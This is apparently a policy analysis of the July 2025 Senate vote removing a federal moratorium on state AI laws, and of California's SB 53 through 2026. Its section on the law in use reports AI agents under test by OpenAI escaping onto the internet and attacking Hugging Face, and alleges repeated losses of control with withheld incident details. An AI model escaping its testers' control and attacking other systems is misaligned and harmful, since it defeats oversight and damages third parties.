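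Blackburn, Hawley and Paul brought the count to 50. Then Susan Collins of Maine, one of the more moderate Republicans, became a cosponsor. Cruz told a reporter at about 10 p.m. that "the night is young", but he now needed to win back a Republican or get a Democrat's vote.

Cruz's best remaining hope was President Trump. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, had supported the pause. The moratorium's supporters hoped that Trump would publicly endorse the compromise, and a rumour put his statement at 1 a.m., but it never came. Cruz later told the Senate that Trump had privately called the deal "a terrific agreement", according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025).

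The Senate reached Blackburn's amendment after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz withdrew the compromise and said it would have "passed easily" if she had not backed out. He blamed outside interests, among them China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the Republican governors. Then he urged the Senate to adopt her amendment and suggested a voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, Axios reported. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). The amendment also removed the $500 million in new broadband money (Communications Daily, *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline*, 2025).

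### Why the margin misleads

Cruz voted to strike his own provision, so not all 99 votes came from opponents of a moratorium. The one vote against the amendment, from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, is not clear evidence of support for a moratorium either. Tillis opposed the whole budget bill and had just announced his retirement. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that he thought Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle.

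Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had argued against a patchwork of state laws, said that Republican leaders had planned a 100–0 vote. Blackburn's reversal had thrown their side into confusion just before the final vote on the budget bill, and a unanimous vote would reunite it without making anyone take responsibility for the defeat. Chilson called the result "a really close win for opponents of the moratorium". He had a reason to play down the loss, but Mowshowitz, who welcomed the result, believed him.

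The known positions fit Chilson's account. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Collins had come out against the provision by Monday night. The Congressional Record also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor of the amendment, though she may have joined after the outcome was clear. If Johnson had held to his earlier opposition, that would make six Republicans and 53 votes to strike the provision. There were probably others, since Davis posted during the night that there were "more than 3" and that the dam was breaking. The roll call doesn't show how many of the remaining Republicans would have voted to strike if Cruz had kept fighting. Nguyen took the 52 Republican votes as a display of the populists' power, which gives too much weight to votes cast after the question was settled.

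Passing the budget bill was also more urgent for Republican leaders. Trump wanted it by July 4, and they still lacked the votes. It passed later that day, 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, told MIT Technology Review that the administration may have been willing to give up the moratorium to meet the deadline, according to the Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs In on the AI Moratorium Defeat*. This would explain why nobody tried to negotiate a third version on Monday night, though not why Blackburn rejected the second.

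### Who changed Blackburn's mind

Hawley, Paul, Collins and Murkowski could have supplied the four votes without Blackburn, so her reversal may not have been necessary. But Collins signed on only after Blackburn had changed sides, and Collins and Murkowski probably would not both have opposed a deal that the moratorium's best-known Republican critic had accepted.

The evidence of influence on Blackburn is strongest for the legal analysis. Bullock and Arnold published their warning about the ELVIS Act within hours of the deal, advocates were circulating it the next day, and on Tuesday Blackburn said that there were "problems with the language". She did not say who had pointed them out. A week later, her article *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025) cited the ELVIS Act and the opposition of state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, but mentioned neither Bannon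 nor any advocacy group. The governors had written two days before the compromise, so their letter cannot explain why she accepted the deal on Sunday and rejected it on Monday.

Bannon and Davis claimed the most credit. Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, but he is the only source for those figures. He also said that he had told "key people" in the administration not to support the deal, and according to Transformer, he claimed to have spoken to Trump himself. Trump's silence is consistent with Davis's account, but Trump may just have been unwilling to back a losing side. After Nguyen's article was published, Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to withdraw from the deal.

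Some independent evidence supports their story. Bannon announced Blackburn's decision two hours before she did, so he was almost certainly in touch with her. Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists, most of whom had no reason to flatter him, told Nguyen that he and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute more or less agreed, telling Nguyen that it "basically went down the way" the two men described. Blackburn's language also changed. On Friday her spokesperson spoke of protecting "creators, kids, and all individuals", but by Monday night the phrase was "kids, creators, and conservatives". That looks like a response to pressure from the right, though she may have been appealing to the right on her own initiative.

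The timing does not show whether the legal analysis or the *War Room* broadcast swayed Blackburn, because both came before the first signs that she was wavering. The two also complemented each other, since Bannon could offer her political cover and the analysis gave her a reason to leave the deal that had nothing to do with him.

Encode's part is harder to isolate. In a press release on June 28, the day before the compromise, it described itself as a leader of more than 140 groups. The groups' letter was already public and did not prevent the deal. The June 30 letter is better evidence of Encode's influence. Encode and its partners used it to attack the burden clause on the day Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and Cantwell's staff passed it on. However, there is no public evidence that it reached Blackburn or changed her mind.

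Some of the campaign's language had spread. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing an AI company over her son's death, wrote to lawmakers in the last week of June that the moratorium would give AI companies "exactly what they want", with "no rules and no accountability". Encode and its partners had used almost the same words since May. They had helped to supply a case against the moratorium that people with no interest in SB 53 could adopt. That was a real contribution, but it was not the same as winning over the decisive senator.

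### Whether a narrower moratorium would have passed

Transformer similarly wrote that without the work of Encode, ARI, the Institute for Law & AI and others, Blackburn "may not have changed her mind". But it described the result as a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been ready to accept a moratorium when she thought that children and artists were exempt. Transformer was willing to bet that a moratorium would have passed if Cruz had proposed one that covered only laws on extreme risks, like SB 1047.

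Mowshowitz agreed, writing that "all the important opposition came from the Republican side" and that it was about large technology companies, children, copyright and bias against conservatives. He also pointed out that only a few defectors are needed to block a bill, while passing one requires a different coalition. At least one nonprofit, the Alliance for Secure AI, tried to raise more extreme risks with conservatives. It planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax that recalled warnings by conservative politicians, including Cruz, about superhuman AI "going rogue". Nothing suggests that these advertisements changed any votes.

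Later events support part of Transformer's prediction. In December 2025 Blackburn proposed a national AI law of her own, and Davis praised it for carrying out Trump's policy of ending the "50-state patchwork", according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Neither Blackburn nor Davis had been defending state regulation as such.

But the bet also assumes that the other opponents would have behaved as she did. Paul and Greene objected on federalism grounds, which would apply equally to a narrow moratorium, and most Democrats would probably have opposed it too. Cruz would have had a better chance with the governors and the child-safety groups, because few states had laws on extreme risks to lose. California was one of the few states with a serious bill under way, SB 53, which such a moratorium would have directly targeted.

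## What the vote meant for SB 53

Later on July 1, the day the US Senate removed the moratorium, the California Assembly's Judiciary Committee approved SB 53 by 12 votes to 0. The bill was then much smaller than the law Governor Newsom signed in September. It protected whistleblowers at large AI developers and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research. No legislator had yet voted against it. *CA SB53* (2025), from the legislative tracker LegiScan, shows that the state Senate had passed it 37–0 on May 28, six days after the US House passed the moratorium.

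### From a whistleblower bill to a safety law

On July 9 Senator Scott Wiener announced the amendments that made SB 53 a safety law. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited their content to a group of experts that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. Companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a protocol for managing catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report for each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state attorney general within 15 days. The bill required developers "to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks", in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing. It did not set a standard of safety. The committee made the bill stricter by adding yearly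 outside audits from 2030, but exempted companies with revenue below $100 million.

Most of the later changes went the other way. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen and said that they answered "opposition concerns". The main ones were:

| | July | September (final) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
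| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Loss of control counts as an incident if it causes | Death, injury or financial damage | Death or injury |

One change made the bill slightly stricter by defining a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, down from 100, or of causing $1 billion in damage. Incident reports would go to the Office of Emergency Services. The final text also had its own small preemption clause, which stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

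Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the cuts to lobbying by the technology industry. The cuts considerably weakened the whistleblower rules, which had been the core of the original bill. The new protection no longer covered engineers who came across a danger unless their job was to manage such risks, and Winshell later called the result an "illusion" of protection. That is too harsh, since safety staff gained a right to report catastrophic dangers and an anonymous internal channel for doing so.

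The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on September 12, the Senate accepted the changes 29–8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on September 29. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

### Whether the moratorium would have killed it

Wiener thinks the moratorium would probably have killed SB 53. No version of it would have stopped California from passing the bill, and the threat alone had not slowed it in May or June, when it was a whistleblower bill that nobody opposed and was easy to vote for. But after July, Wiener had to get a much larger bill past the industry's objections and persuade a governor who had vetoed its predecessor. Both would have been harder if the attorney general could not enforce the law.

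The July amendments came eight days after the federal vote, which seems to support him. But Newsom's experts had only published their final report in June, so Wiener had reason to wait for it whatever Congress did.

How far he was right depends on which federal text would have become law. The House version would have made SB 53's safety duties unenforceable until 2035, because the bill relied on civil penalties and its rules applied only to AI developers. California could have tried to use the exception for criminal penalties by making violations a crime, but a legislature that had cut the maximum fine by nine-tenths to satisfy opponents was unlikely to do that. CalCompute would have survived, because building a computing cluster does not regulate anyone. Some developers would also have kept publishing safety policies voluntarily, as several already did. California could not have used SB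 53 to penalise them for stopping, but it might still have used its general unfair competition statute against companies that misled the public about their risks.

The Senate version, at least as Ted Cruz described it, was much less dangerous to California because it bound only states that took a share of the new $500 million in broadband money. California's allocation under the original BEAD program was about $1.86 billion. If the Commerce Department had divided the new money in the same proportions, the state would have received roughly $22 million. Accepting that money would have put the whole $1.86 billion at risk if California later enforced SB 53. A state government that wanted the law could easily have turned down $22 million.

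Under Cantwell's reading, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could have held up California's broadband plan until the state took the new money, and Newsom would have had to weigh $1.86 billion against a transparency law. He might well have vetoed the bill, or legislators might have dropped the July amendments before it reached him. Even the risk of a long dispute with the Commerce Department would have given the bill's opponents a strong argument.

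The Cruz–Blackburn compromise kept the link to the new money but shortened the moratorium to five years, so if California had accepted the money, it could have begun enforcing SB 53 in 2030. Until then, the compromise's list of protected laws would not have helped SB 53, which, unlike the ELVIS Act, fitted none of the categories well. Because SB 53 applied only to frontier developers, it would also almost certainly have failed the "undue or disproportionate burden" test as Bullock and Arnold read it.

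Wiener was right about the House text, if "killed" includes passing a law that the state could not enforce. He was probably wrong about the last Senate drafts if Cruz's account of them was correct, but he may have been right if Cantwell's was. Nobody could have known in July 2025 which account would prevail.

### The whistleblower rules

SB 53's whistleblower rules had a better chance of surviving the moratorium than the rest of the bill. California already protected employees in every industry who reported a suspected breach of the law, and that statute would have survived because it was generally applicable. But an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may have no breach to report, since building the model may be legal. SB 53 closed this gap by covering reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company had broken no law.

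The new rules were not generally applicable because they covered only frontier developers. California's better argument would have been that they did not regulate AI at all. The House text covered laws regulating AI models and systems, but a ban on punishing whistleblowers regulates the employer and doesn't change how the model works. A judge inclined to read preemption narrowly could have accepted that argument. Encode and its partners evidently didn't want to rely on it, since their letters listed whistleblower protections among the laws the moratorium would block.

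The legislature could also have extended the new protection to workers in every industry. That would have been safer in court, but it would probably have turned many more employers against the bill.

### Why SB 53 passed

Removing the moratorium made an enforceable law possible. It did not supply the votes or Newsom's signature, and several other causes explain those better.

Newsom had partly committed himself to regulating AI when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that California would not abandon its responsibility, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. The working group he then convened recommended transparency, and Wiener wrote its recommendations into SB 53. Vetoing a bill based on advice he had asked for would have been awkward for Newsom.

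The bill also required much less than SB 1047, which would have required shutdown capabilities and outside audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a new state agency. SB 53 mostly wrote into law what the largest developers had already promised to do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared bills across states through June 2026 and found that those mirroring industry practice had become law while the most ambitious had failed.

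Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the final amendments. The endorsement made it harder for opponents to argue that the bill was unworkable for the companies it covered. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further, and two other business groups opposed it outright. By the time Anthropic endorsed the bill, it had passed most of its committees and lost its audit requirement, so the endorsement probably mattered more to Newsom than to the legislature.

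Revanur conceded in her 80,000 Hours interview that this was not a victory against all odds. The vote counts support her view. Even after the July expansion, no more than eight members of either chamber voted against the bill.

The sponsors used the federal vote as an argument. In a press release on the July amendments, Encode AI (2025) noted that they came after the moratorium's "demise" and called itself "instrumental" in rallying the opposition. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, said in the same release that California should act because the federal government had not. Encode also claimed to have led five letters representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. It led fewer than five of the better-known letters, so the count presumably includes the state lawmakers' letter and a separate one from parents.

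The strongest argument for Encode's contribution to SB 53 is that if the moratorium had survived in its House form, none of these other causes would have given California an enforceable law. This does not show that the campaign won SB 53 any votes. If the realistic alternative was Cruz's last draft, the campaign may have spared California little more than having to refuse a small grant.

### The defence bill and the executive order

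In November 2025 President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. This time SB 53 was already law, and its defenders could cite it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did so in a letter opposing the plan. He also joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general (California Attorney General, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up for States’*). In a House letter, the California Democrat Matsui (2025) described SB 53 as "a common-sense framework" that could fit with later federal standards. Encode's coalition stayed united, and the attempt to add preemption failed.

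Trump then acted without Congress, using a December 11 executive order to direct the attorney general to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to the part of their BEAD money not needed for building networks. This revived a version of the broadband condition that the Senate had removed, but on weaker legal ground, because an executive order cannot displace state law the way a statute can. Wiener called the order "outrageous" and proposed SB 53 as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

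The task force's first success was against Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state over its AI act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court order blocked enforcement within three days, Jung wrote. Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law in May, before any court had ruled on whether the original was valid. The episode showed that a lawsuit may be enough to make a state retreat, though it did not establish that the federal government can defeat a state AI law in court.

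The Federal Trade Commission tried another approach on July 1, 2026, a year to the day after the Senate vote. It proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override acts like Colorado's where they conflict (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each of these moves, replied that the commission lacks the power to do this. The theory fits SB 53 poorly anyway, because SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they manage risks and does not regulate their models' answers to users.

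### A federal replacement

Until June 2026 the administration and its allies had offered little in place of the state laws they wanted to remove. Then Jay Obernolte, who had said that Congress could not preempt "something with nothing", released a draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their Great American AI Act would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That would have covered SB 53. In return, the draft included federal rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, as well as independent verification, which SB 53 had lost when its audit requirement was removed (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

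This proposal was harder for safety advocates to oppose than the moratorium. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it preempted too much. He had co-written the 2025 analyses of the moratorium, so his praise for the federal rules carries some weight.

Encode's responses to the order and the draft are harder to trace than its 2025 letters, but it had already stated its position. In October 2025 Adam Billen told TechCrunch that he expected backers of a federal standard to present it as a middle ground, though in practice it would override state laws. He said SB 53 dealt with a particular set of risks and would be a poor substitute for every state law on AI. The June draft resembled his prediction, although it targeted laws on model development rather than state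 AI laws in general.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Two of these are the core of SB 53. The bill's list doesn't include whistleblower protection, so SB 53's whistleblower provisions would probably survive. The word "new" could be read as sparing duties already in force, but the sponsors' summary promised uniform national standards (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)), which suggests they meant to replace SB 53's rules as well.

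### The law in use

SB 53 faced its first serious test that same month, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The September 2025 cuts are a likely reason. The July text counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which could plausibly have covered an attack on another company's systems, but the final law required death or bodily injury.

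Wiener said that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, and in 2025 it had asked Washington for preemption.

In November Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. Both are general laws, so the case gives some support to those who argued in 2025 that ordinary law could deal with harm from AI. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times and withheld details of its other incidents. Opponents of the moratorium had warned that regulators relying on ordinary law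 would face this difficulty.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reported that SB 53 had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This makes SB 53 more influential, but each new state law also strengthens the argument for a single federal standard.

As of December 2026, SB 53 remained in force and Congress had passed nothing to displace it. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers from January. On November 19, Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act set a minimum and let states keep stricter rules. Under that proposal, the greatest threat to SB 53 would come from the concessions in the law itself. A federal audit requirement, for example, would go beyond anything in SB 53, which would survive only where it protected the public better than the federal act.
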